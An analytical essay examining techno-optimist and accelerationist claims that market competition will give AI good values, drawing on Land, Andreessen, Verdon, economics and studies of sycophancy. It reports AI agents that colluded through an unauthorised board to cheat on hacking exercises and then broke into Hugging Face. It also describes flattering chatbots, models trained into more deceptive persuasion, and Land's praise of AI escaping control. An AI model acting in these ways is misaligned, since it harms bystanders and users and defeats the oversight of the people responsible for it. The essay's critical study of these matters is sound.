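# Techno-optimists and accelerationists on markets as the way AI gets good values

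## Who holds the view, and what each means by good values

Techno-optimism and accelerationism are loose names for a set of beliefs, common among technology investors and startup founders, that new technology is the main source of progress and that governments should not slow it down. The most outspoken version is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022 and whose members want companies to develop technology and AI as fast as possible in free markets. Some people in these circles argue that markets will also give AI good values. Because companies that sell AI compete for customers, they expect the systems that spread to be safe, reliable, and responsive to what people want. They think regulators and safety teams would do the job worse, because they have less information than a market brings together and have interests of their own.

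The claim is that market discipline, the pressure on a seller to improve or close because buyers can go elsewhere, will produce alignment. Alignment here means making an AI system act as intended, which raises the question of whose intentions or values count. A chatbot that helps its owner defraud pensioners is acting as the owner intended, but most people would think it was behaving badly. How reassuring the claim is therefore depends on what counts as good behaviour, and its proponents do not agree on that at all.

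The oldest source is Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick until he resigned in 1998. He published the essay "Machinic Desire" in 1993 and presented "Meltdown" at a Warwick conference in May 1994. Both are in his 2011 collection *Fanged Noumena*.

The e/acc movement got its philosophy in July 2022, when the Twitter account Beff Jezos and a co-author, @bayeslord, posted *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Forbes later revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon defended the ideas under his own name in a December 2023 podcast interview with Fridman, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. In July 2026 the physicist Steve Hsu also interviewed him for the podcast Manifold, in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*.

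Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape, published two essays in 2023: "Why AI Will Save the World" in June and the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October. Roberts (2023), an editor at Fortune, thought the manifesto "less notable for its substance than for its style". Andreessen's firm seems to think more highly of it, since on 1 January 2026 it reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's 2023 podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, under the label "Perennial".

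Only Verdon says outright that markets will give AI good values. He told Fridman that the market "will positively select for AIs that are more reliable, more safe". Andreessen defends markets in general, and separately attacks AI regulation and "AI alignment". Land would reject Verdon's claim, but Verdon and Andreessen both borrow from him.

Both Andreessen and Verdon have money in AI. Andreessen is a general partner of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Verdon is founder and chief executive of Extropic, which builds a new kind of computing hardware for AI. The venture firm also gives Verdon a platform. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, Lazzarin (2026) hosted a debate on a16z's podcast between him and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Verdon told Hsu that the "ultimate good" is the total intelligence of civilisation,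 which he calculates by multiplying the power civilisation uses by the intelligence it extracts per watt. He also spoke of getting 10,000 times more intelligence per watt from the kind of hardware he is developing. His company's product is therefore meant to increase one of the two factors in his definition of the good. He admits to bias about his own hardware. His financial interest does not refute his argument, but readers should know about it.

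### Land: capital as the artificial intelligence

Land starts from cybernetics, the study of feedback. In a positive feedback circuit, the output strengthens its own cause, so the process escalates, whereas a thermostat uses negative feedback to return a room to its set temperature. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) describes capitalism as a positive feedback circuit in which commerce and industry "mutually excite each other". Cheaper goods enlarge the market, sales in a larger market pay for more machines, and more machines make goods cheaper. Techno-capital is the name for technology and markets as one such self-reinforcing process.

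"Machinic Desire" moves from a runaway economy to an artificial intelligence by treating the price system as a machine for calculating. Prices turn every question about what is worth doing into a quantity, money flows to whatever answer is profitable, and some of that money buys better machines for producing and calculating. Nothing in this process protects people's place in it. "Meltdown" explains that a firm books human work as a wage cost, so it always has a motive to replace that work with equipment. In the text's words, "Man is something for it to overcome: a problem, drag." Owners do not control the process either, because they prosper only while they maximise profit, and Land thought that even they were being absorbed into automated finance.

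Land sees capitalism, apart from its workers and owners, as a process that computes, improves itself and has no aim beyond its own growth. This is what he means when he calls the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". In the 2017 essay he writes more plainly that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." He calls the process "inherently nihilistic" and recognises no human standard by which to judge it, so it would make no sense to ask him whether its values are good.

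In a passage on AI control, "Meltdown" describes an AI that arrives in the world as somebody's property, chained up in "Asimov-ROM" (a joke about hard-wiring Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a chip). "Turing cops" are already waiting for it, and it has to be cunning from the start. Land sides with the AI and does not intend his line "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future" as a warning.

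It is hard to know how much of this to treat as argument. The editors of *Fanged Noumena* call the essays "theory-fictions", and they contain little that can be tested. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land's idea of capital, grants that he follows real tendencies of capitalism, but finds contradictions that make it reasonable to doubt the break he celebrates between capital and human subjectivity. That doubt seems right for the economy so far. Somebody has to want the goods, and as long as that somebody is a person, businesses must satisfy human wishes at least well enough to get paid. Land's picture becomes more plausible to the extent that firms and machines come to buy mainly from each other.

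### Andreessen: a tool that serves its owners

One part of the manifesto is titled "The Techno-Capital Machine", a phrase Andreessen credits to Land. He keeps Land's idea that technology and markets drive each other upward without end, but draws the opposite conclusion, that the machine "serves us".

Andreessen gives his reasons in the June essay on a16z's website. When machines make production cheaper, prices fall, and buyers spend the money they save on new things that somebody must make. He says this cycle never ends, quoting the economist Milton Friedman: "Human wants and needs are endless". Even if machines replaced all existing human labour, he argues, prices would drop almost to zero, spending power would soar, and entrepreneurs would hire as many people and as much AI as they could. People would therefore remain the customers, and producers would have to please them. The argument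 depends on those customers having incomes, and on this point his view differs from Land's. If machines cost less than workers in the old industries, Andreessen needs to explain why the new ones would hire people.

He describes AI as a computer program, "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". He says it has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. Good and bad therefore depend on what people get out of AI, which he judges by an ordinary human standard, what people want for themselves. His list of what intelligence improves includes health, income, parenting and life satisfaction, and he praises the market economy for coming ever closer to "delivering everything everyone could conceivably want".

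The toaster argument is weak because a thing does not have to be alive to steer towards an outcome. A chess program is not alive, but it will still take its opponent's queen. The engineering side of alignment concerns what a system steers towards and whether its builders chose that, and a program without any inner life can steer towards something they did not choose.

Andreessen dismisses that problem, so for him alignment raises only the question "Whose human values?" He answers by drawing on the fights over social media moderation, which he says he watched from a front-row seat. He grants that free speech is never absolute, since every country makes some content illegal and nearly every society bans child pornography and incitement to violence. But once a company has a system for removing the worst material, he argues, government agencies and activist groups never stop pressing it to remove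 more. He sees the same people, a narrow slice of America's coastal elites, now deciding what AI may say. He thinks the stakes are higher this time because AI is "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world".

Researchers who feared extinction had already used "AI alignment" for years to mean getting a system to pursue what its designers meant. He is wrong to say that the term displaced "AI safety" when worry shifted from extinction to hate speech and misinformation. His attack therefore applies to content policy but not to the engineering, which matters even to someone who despises every speech code, because they still need a coding assistant that does not delete the wrong files.

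Although the history is bad, the question of whose values AI gets remains. Employees of a few companies decide what a chatbot will refuse to discuss. Nobody elected them, and people who share their politics can easily find their choices reasonable.

### Verdon: growth as the measure of good

Verdon wants a standard that doesn't depend on human taste, and he looks for it in thermodynamics. The *Notes* argue for this standard in a series of short steps.

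The first concerns free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. Verdon takes from the physicist Jeremy England the idea of dissipative adaptation: matter in a flow of energy rearranges itself so as to draw in more of that energy and preserve its own form. Verdon traces this to the fluctuation theorems of Jarzynski and Crooks. In one common form they compare the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

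$$\frac{P(\text{forward})}{P(\text{backward})} = e^{\Delta S/k}$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the entropy the process produces (roughly, how much it spreads energy out so that it can no longer be used) and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces entropy of $10k$ is about 22,000 times more likely than its reversal. Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy.

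Verdon treats evolution as a special case of this pattern, because living things burn free energy and burn more of it when they replicate. He sees intelligence as the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, since an animal that spots patterns can find food without waiting for its descendants to evolve. He places "meta-organisms", such as companies and states, a level above individual minds. These compete for resources, and capitalism directs the resources to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole, so he considers capitalism "a form of intelligence". A footnote credits Land with stressing the same point, and in 2026 Verdon told Hsu that he is "Landian" in this sense.

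Verdon gets from there to free markets by using the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose two AI products have equal shares of a market, and use of one grows by 1% a year while use of the other grows by 3%. The faster one gains share, so average growth climbs above 2%. If both grow at 2%, their shares and the average growth rate stay the same. Selection works on variety, so Verdon wants many competing experiments, and he thinks that central control destroys variety and lacks the information to replace it. Fitness in the theorem means only getting copied, so the result holds whether or not the trait that gets a product copied is admirable.

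The conclusion is that e/acc should follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations and help the process along. The movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they command. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version, the rank is $K = (\log_{10} P - 6)/10$, with $P$ in watts. Humanity, at roughly $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts, scores about 0.73. By this measure, a civilisation of machines with no people and a thousand times the power would be better than ours, with a score of 1.03.

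Verdon sounds more moderate in conversation than his scale suggests. He told Fridman that the likeliest future is one in which humans augment themselves with AI, and he told Hsu that he hopes for symbiosis. He also wants alignment to run in both directions, with machines adjusting to human will and human culture adjusting to the "persistence of machines". He explained to Hsu that some of his earlier bravado was an act: Beff Jezos was a character, and he took the position furthest from prevailing opinion because the platform rewarded extremes. The thermodynamics was not part of that act, since he also argued it at length as himself.

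The physics supports less than he claims. The equation compares a process with its own reversal. It does not rank two different futures, because that ranking also depends on how easily matter can reach each of them. For example, a forest fire dissipates energy far faster than a forest does, yet forests stand for centuries.

### Why likely is not the same as good

Even if the physics were sound, it would show only which futures are probable, and a probable future can be bad. A reader's comment under the *Notes* illustrates this with a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor spends the appointment explaining nitrogen mineralization, and the explanation may be true, but it doesn't justify refusing treatment. Philosophers call this the is-ought problem, which goes back to David Hume, who noticed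 how often writers slip from describing what is the case to claiming what ought to be. Verdon does this in the Fridman interview. He says that, under the laws of physics, systems optimised for growth are more likely in the future, "And so we should aim" to share in that future by accelerating.

Verdon's claims about inevitability are also hard to reconcile. He told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress, but that a world government could stifle it and leave the Earth defenceless against an asteroid. Unstoppable progress would need no movement to speed it up. If people can stop it, however, physics doesn't determine their choice, and they need some other reason to choose growth. Verdon might say that the tendency is only statistical, with "fluctuations" along the way, but then a civilisation that decides to go slowly doesn't violate any physical law.

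Verdon's best answer is the slogan "accelerate or die", though he does not present it as a reply to Hume. Whatever a person cares about, such as a family, a company or a set of ideas, has to survive in order to matter later, and things that stop adapting lose out to things that keep adapting. Read this way, the argument does not require the universe to have a will, because the "ought" comes from the listener, who already wants something to last. Verdon adds that rival moralities also aim at persistence but measure it less well. Pleasure and pain evolved as rough signals of whether an organism is likely to persist, and a civilisation that maximises the signal ends up with slot machines and addictive video feeds. He says it is better to measure persistence directly.

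The point about signals fails because pain may have evolved to warn of danger without danger being the only thing wrong with it. Giving morphine to a dying patient does not help anyone persist, yet hardly anyone thinks it worthless. Verdon relies on the same intuition. He told Hsu that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics, but in the same answer he urged people not to cause "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future.

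The survival argument is much stronger, and it gives most people a reason to want capable technology. But it is a reason to grow for the sake of something, and it no longer applies where growth would replace that thing. Hsu raised this case with Verdon, describing a person who accepts the whole trend but still says that nothing better than humans could make up for the loss of humans. Verdon replied that evolution had selected for such attachments and that one should take a wider view of all the tribes and ideas competing to persist. His reply explains why people have the attachment but gives them no reason to drop it, since a parent can want her children to have a future without being mistaken about physics.

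## How buyers are supposed to select for safe AI

Verdon gave his fullest argument when Fridman asked him whether anyone should weigh the dangers of AI before building it as fast as possible. He began by saying that a company that deploys an AI system "is liable for or should be liable for" the results. The customers he has in mind are mainly businesses that put AI into their own products. Suppose a bank gives its clients a chatbot for financial advice. If the bank has to pay for ruinous advice, it will look for a model that doesn't give any, and the companies that want the bank's business will spend money on reliability. Verdon says he supports "reliability engineering" but thinks the market achieves it more efficiently than regulation does.

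The bank still needs a way to tell a reliable model from a well-advertised one. Fridman read out several proposals from a group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI. The group wanted AI labs to admit independent auditors, and companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Verdon called the one-third figure arbitrary, arguing that companies will spend as much on safety as they need to sell their products. He expected auditing firms to "naturally pop up" anyway, since customers will want test results from someone other than the seller.

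Verdon also sees the process as a kind of evolution. Companies run many copies of the models that people find useful and stop running the rest, which puts selection pressure on AI. He compares this to how people turned wolves into dogs, and he thinks it gives us a chance to "achieve highly aligned AI".

Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) describes market discipline in general and doesn't apply it to AI. When buyers stay away, he writes, the seller "either learns and changes" or "exits the market". A monopoly can ignore its customers, and he gives its motto as "We don't care, because we don't have to."

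### Which dangers buyers can punish

Buyers can discipline a seller this way only if they notice the defect and suffer from it themselves. They also need a better product to switch to, and the damage must be small enough for everyone to recover and try again.

Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) makes much the same distinction. His example of success is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers learned to build much safer jets. The danger was obvious to passengers and airlines, who were also the ones exposed to it.

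Even in the Comet's case, government action supplemented market discipline. After two more Comets broke up in the air in 1954, the British government grounded the fleet. Government engineers found the cause, metal fatigue, by pumping water in and out of a fuselage until it burst, and a public inquiry gave every manufacturer the explanation. Nielsen grants in passing that markets have often supplied safety with "a regulatory assist".

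His story about refrigerators is more troubling for Verdon. Early models used ammonia as a coolant, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Buyers wanted safer refrigerators, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. These made kitchens safer but damaged the ozone layer, which scientists took decades to work out. No family could have discovered the damage from its own refrigerator, and a family that paid extra for a harmless coolant would have received almost none of the benefit. Ending the use of CFCs took an international treaty.

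Some customers want the dangerous version of an AI. Nielsen describes an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group, in which participants tried to get two versions of the Llama 2 language model to help them obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused. A version altered to remove the refusals gave some participants nearly all the key information. Fridman objected to Verdon that buyers often have poor information, and Verdon replied that this is why we need free speech and freedom of information. Better information would help customers who don't know that a product is dangerous, but it wouldn't stop those who want it because it is dangerous. For centuries, dog breeders have likewise supplied owners who want a dog that bites strangers.

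### What liability can fix

An externality is a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, and it can lead customers to choose unsafe products. Suppose that making an AI product safe adds $2 per user to its price, but prevents $1 of harm to the user and $10 of harm to other people. A customer who buys the unsafe version saves $2 and suffers $1 more harm, so she comes out $1 ahead, and a seller who offers only the safe version loses her as a customer. Her choice saves $2 but causes $11 of harm in total.

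If the seller has to pay for all the harm, the unsafe product costs its maker an extra $11 per user in compensation, while the safe one costs an extra $2. The safe product is then $9 cheaper to supply, so customers will choose it even if they don't consider outsiders.

Verdon's argument therefore depends mostly on liability, which is created by law. His phrase "is liable for or should be liable for" blurs the difference between a duty that exists and one that a legislature or a court has yet to create. The Bengio and Hinton group also wanted companies to be liable for "foreseeable and preventable harms", so on this point Verdon is closer to his opponents than either side's rhetoric suggests.

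An accelerationist still has a good reason to prefer liability to rules made in advance, because a judge doesn't need to know beforehand which precautions work. The company knows its own product best, and the threat of paying large damages gives it a reason to find out which ones do.

An estimate cited in Andreessen's manifesto suggests an objection to full liability, but the objection holds only where the benefits, like the harms, go mostly to people who never pay for the product. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create. At that rate, a company whose product does $100 of good and $10 of harm would earn $2 and, under full liability, owe $10, which could drive a worthwhile product off the market. But if most of the $100 goes to the buyers, the company can raise its price by $10 and they will still be far ahead.

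A more serious difficulty is that a company can't lose more than it has. Take a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, and a precaution costing $500 million that would prevent it. The precaution is worth

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \$1\text{ trillion} = \$1\text{ billion}$$

to society, so somebody should pay for it. A company worth $100 billion would be bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so the precaution saves the company only

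$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$100\text{ million}.$$

The company will skip the precaution even if the law makes it fully liable, because it would have to be worth $500 billion before the precaution paid for itself. This is awkward for Verdon, who relies on liability but also wants AI in the hands of "every hacker out there, every grad student, every kid in their mom's basement". A court can recover very little money from a kid, so the decentralisation he wants makes liability weaker.

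Governments handle a similar problem with cars by making drivers buy insurance. That is regulation too, but it lets insurers, who have money at stake, judge the risk. Insurers might also produce the auditors that Verdon expects. Underwriters Laboratories, the best-known American tester of electrical goods, began in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who stood to gain from fewer fires. But the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis show why it matters a great deal who pays the auditor. The banks that sold mortgage securities also paid the agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave their top grade to many securities that later collapsed.

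### The break-in at Hugging Face

An accident in July 2026 tested several parts of the argument. On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that helped investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

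METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reconstructed the events. The agents set up the board on the first day and used it to organise cheating, for instance by trying to replace the program they had to hack with a dummy. They were still looking for ways to cheat on the exercises when they began the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, which wound down the next day. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that they got in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

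OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack on Hugging Face mainly to an internal prototype "not intended for release". Customers had not chosen that model, so they could not stop buying it, and an auditor who certified only products on sale would not have examined it. Hugging Face was a bystander and could not have protected itself by choosing a different chatbot.

Customers who wanted to punish OpenAI afterwards would also have had trouble finding a better seller. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that California had singled the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

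Verdon's prediction about auditors partly came true. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and also brought in the security company CrowdStrike. But it invited them after the accident and removed some figures from METR's published report to protect its intellectual property. METR now wants companies to log such incidents routinely and let independent researchers examine the worst ones.

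In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Bonta argues that the company's weak safeguards make it a public nuisance and that its promises about safety are deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and to take away any profits from the risky practices. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". Verdon could fairly say this is his system working, since a company may be held liable for what its AI did. But a state official had to bring the case, four months after the attack, and it is still undecided.

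The 2026 break-in, in which several hundred agents attacked an outside company to cheat on a test, also bears on Andreessen's premise that AI has no goals. In his June 2023 essay for a16z, he calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", because evolution has not bred AI to fight for survival, and he asks people who have this fear, "What is the testable hypothesis?" The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputed Andreessen's reasoning in a reply that same year, when the argument was still mostly about hypothetical systems.

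Nothing in the episode suggests that the agents were alive or wished anyone harm. Andreessen could also say that the goal was OpenAI's, because OpenAI had told the agents to do well on the exercises. But that reply gives up the reassuring part of his premise, because the agents kept working towards an outcome by means their owner had not approved. A company that wants to prevent this has an engineering problem, whether or not it uses the word "goal". Verdon can't use Andreessen's point about evolution, because he thinks the market is now putting AI through a struggle for survival.

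### A mathematical case for competition

Verdon offers no proof that competition produces alignment, but *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim for an idealised market.

In their model, a user called Alice has to choose an action, and several AI providers know things that she doesn't. Each provider has its own preferences about what she does. In one of their examples, a doctor consults AI models from rival drug companies. Each model aims to help the patient get well but is also biased towards its own company's drugs. The doctor can't fully trust any of them, but their biases cancel out, so the average of the models' preferences exactly matches the doctor's.

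The general assumption is that Alice's values lie close to some weighted average of the providers' values. Write $u_A(a,y)$ for how good action $a$ is for Alice when the state of the world is $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ for how good it is for provider $i$, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Then there must be weights $w_i$, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every action and every state

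$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u_A(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

In the version of the model closest to an ordinary market, Alice tests every provider's AI and then uses only the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, where no provider could do better by changing only its own AI, she ends up within $2\varepsilon$ of what a perfectly aligned AI would have given her.

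The doctor's case, where $\varepsilon$ is zero, shows why. Suppose she is doing worse than she would with an honest model. Any of the companies could release an honest model, and she would switch to it. Because her utility is the average of theirs (give or take a constant), her gain from switching equals their average gain. At least one company would therefore gain by being honest, so the situation was not an equilibrium. When the match is imperfect, each of the two outcomes being compared adds an error of up to $\varepsilon$.

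The experiments give the assumption some support. Collina and colleagues had a language model rate films under 100 differently worded sets of instructions. Measured against real viewers' ratings, the best weighted mix of the model's ratings had about 71% less squared error than the best single set. In a similar test on 1,000 moral scenarios, mixing cut the error by about 52%, but the same language model, following the original wording, stood in for the human, so it was to be expected that the rewordings would cluster around it.

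Everything depends on the biases cancelling out. If every provider earns more when users spend longer with its chatbot, or when it flatters them, then every weighted average contains the same bias, and a hundred more providers of the same kind won't remove it. An appendix to the paper works out how many providers would be enough if their errors were independent and centred on Alice's true values:

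$$k > \frac{\ln(2|A||Y|) - \ln \delta}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $|A|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of possible actions and states, and $\delta$ is the chance of failure. With ten actions, ten states, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 415 providers. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula gives a sufficient number, which isn't necessarily the smallest. But the paper lists only six providers, and their errors are unlikely to be independent because they train their models on much of the same text using similar methods.

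The model also leaves out the reward for being chosen, which is what Verdon cares about most. Its providers want to influence what Alice does, but they gain nothing when she chooses them. A real company wants to be chosen and paid, so it will offer whatever Alice rewards, which is good for her only if she can judge what she is getting. Collina and colleagues assume that she can, and they say that this is idealised. They also acknowledge that all their users share one set of values. Only Alice's interests count in the model, so if she is a fraudster, a market that meets every assumption will supply her with an AI that is very good at helping her commit fraud.

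### When AI does the work and the buying

Verdon told Fridman that "right now" we run AIs that are useful to humans, a claim only about the present. Fridman had just raised an objection from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks agrees that AI development is an evolutionary process but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that companies and armies that hand decisions to AI will tend to beat rivals that wait for slower humans, and that AI systems that are good at gaining influence will tend to spread, since pleasing customers is only one way for a system to be copied.

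*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, raises a similar worry without assuming that any AI seeks power. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to care what people want, even if each replacement looked sensible to whoever made it. This outcome would fit Land's view that capital has no lasting need of humans. It would also break the link between human approval and selection that Verdon's dog analogy depends on. When a company's purchasing agent chooses among other AI services, it selects for whatever helps it finish its task, and human approval matters only if someone further up still checks the result.

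Verdon's answer is that humans with AI are "a very powerful combination", and that it is "not clear" to him that AI alone would win against it. The best-known precedent, chess, is mixed. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, a strong human working with a computer could beat the computer alone, but today a human partner adds little or nothing to the best chess programs. An economy is much less tidy than chess, and people in it have one advantage that chess players lack, because the law lets them own the machines. But Verdon also told Fridman that we will converge on "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth". By that rule, humans would remain partners only while the partnership grew faster than the machines would alone.

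## What competition for users has done to AI behaviour

Companies have competed for chatbot users since late 2022, long enough to give some idea of what those users reward. The best-studied result is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. This is awkward for Verdon because, unlike most product defects, sycophancy pleases users.

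### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

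An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Say an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the thumbs make up a share $w$ of the total, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.7(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w,$$

which is true once $w$ is above 0.2. Past that point training favours flattery, even though the main signal still rates the honest answer higher.

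OpenAI's tests with customers didn't catch the problem. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it based on the users' response, which it now calls "the wrong call". It promises to block future launches over such doubts, even when the user tests look good.

A defender of markets could fairly point out that OpenAI corrected this crude defect quickly. Users posted the silliest answers online, and the company saw that something was wrong within two days of completing the release, when a regulator was unlikely to have even opened an investigation. But people noticed the defect because the flattery was excessive, and subtler flattery may never embarrass the company behind it. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on "short-term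 feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who come to regret the flattery, but not with the users who never regret it.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update that made GPT-4o most flattering, so users weren't asking for that version back, and some simply preferred the way GPT-4o wrote. This is a very clear case of market discipline, since customers threatened to leave and the seller changed course. But their threat to leave doesn't show whether GPT-4o was good for them.

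### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer flattering models and whether the flattery harms them. They first compared the responses of 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with those of people. On average, the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

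The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided against the writer in every post they chose, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. This choice of posts exaggerates the problem somewhat, because any mistake by a model counts as flattery when every writer is in the wrong. Even an impartial judge would make some mistakes, though only a very poor one would make that many.

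Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in one of these quarrels and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of about 25%. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where willingness to make amends fell by 21% to 28%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

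Participants still preferred the flattering AI. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. In one experiment, people who were told the reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who were told it came from a human, but it influenced them just as much.

The comparison behind these results was lopsided. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues (2025 preprint) told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The experiment therefore compared a chatbot that flattered users with one that scolded them. A company could also sell a chatbot that considers the particular quarrel and kindly tells the user when she is wrong, and the experiments don't show that customers would abandon it. The researchers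 also recorded only what people intended to do after a single session. Someone who keeps losing friends after following a chatbot's advice might eventually stop asking for it.

Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy, and they suggest that regulators could require tests for it before a model's release. The evidence supports their doubts, because many participants described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", and people can't avoid flattery they don't recognise. It also suggests that flattery is the kind of shared bias under which the proof by Collina and colleagues does not hold. But the private auditors whom Verdon expects could use the same tests for sycophancy. A published flattery score would help customers who want a candid model to find one, though it would do little for other customers.

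### Models trained to win customers

Businesses also use AI to persuade their customers, which creates a different temptation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models directly on what wins over an audience. The title alludes to an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander used the god Moloch as a symbol of competition that leaves all the competitors worse off.

El and Zou started with two small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. Each model wrote rival versions of a sales pitch for an Amazon product, a campaign statement for a political candidate, or a social media post about a news story. Another language model simulated twenty people, each with a different life story, who chose the version they preferred. The researchers then trained each original model to write more like the winner. In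 a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each version. Finally, GPT-4o checked the messages for deception.

These results are for the text-feedback variant. A 50% win rate would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task | Model | Win rate over untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
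|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract makes this sound more dramatic. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The 188.6% figure is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or about three more in every hundred. The first two pairs also combine results from different models. The 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama and the 22.3% rise in disinformation from Qwen. Both sales figures came from Llama, but from versions trained in different ways.

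The number of deceptive sales pitches rose by three or four across 1,024 test products, which could easily be chance. The increase in Qwen's deceptive social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is harder to attribute to chance. One trained model reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news article gave at least 78. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased with training. All this happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Llama is the exception, as its social media posts became both more popular and less deceptive.

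Simulated audiences are a reasonable way to find out what training does to a model when only approval counts, but they can't show what happens after a sale. One of the trained models described a watch case as silicone, with no basis in the product description. A real customer might return the case and leave a one-star review, which is how sellers are supposed to learn in Andreessen's account, but the simulated customer never receives the case. The simulation is more realistic for elections and news, because voters and readers seldom check what they are told.

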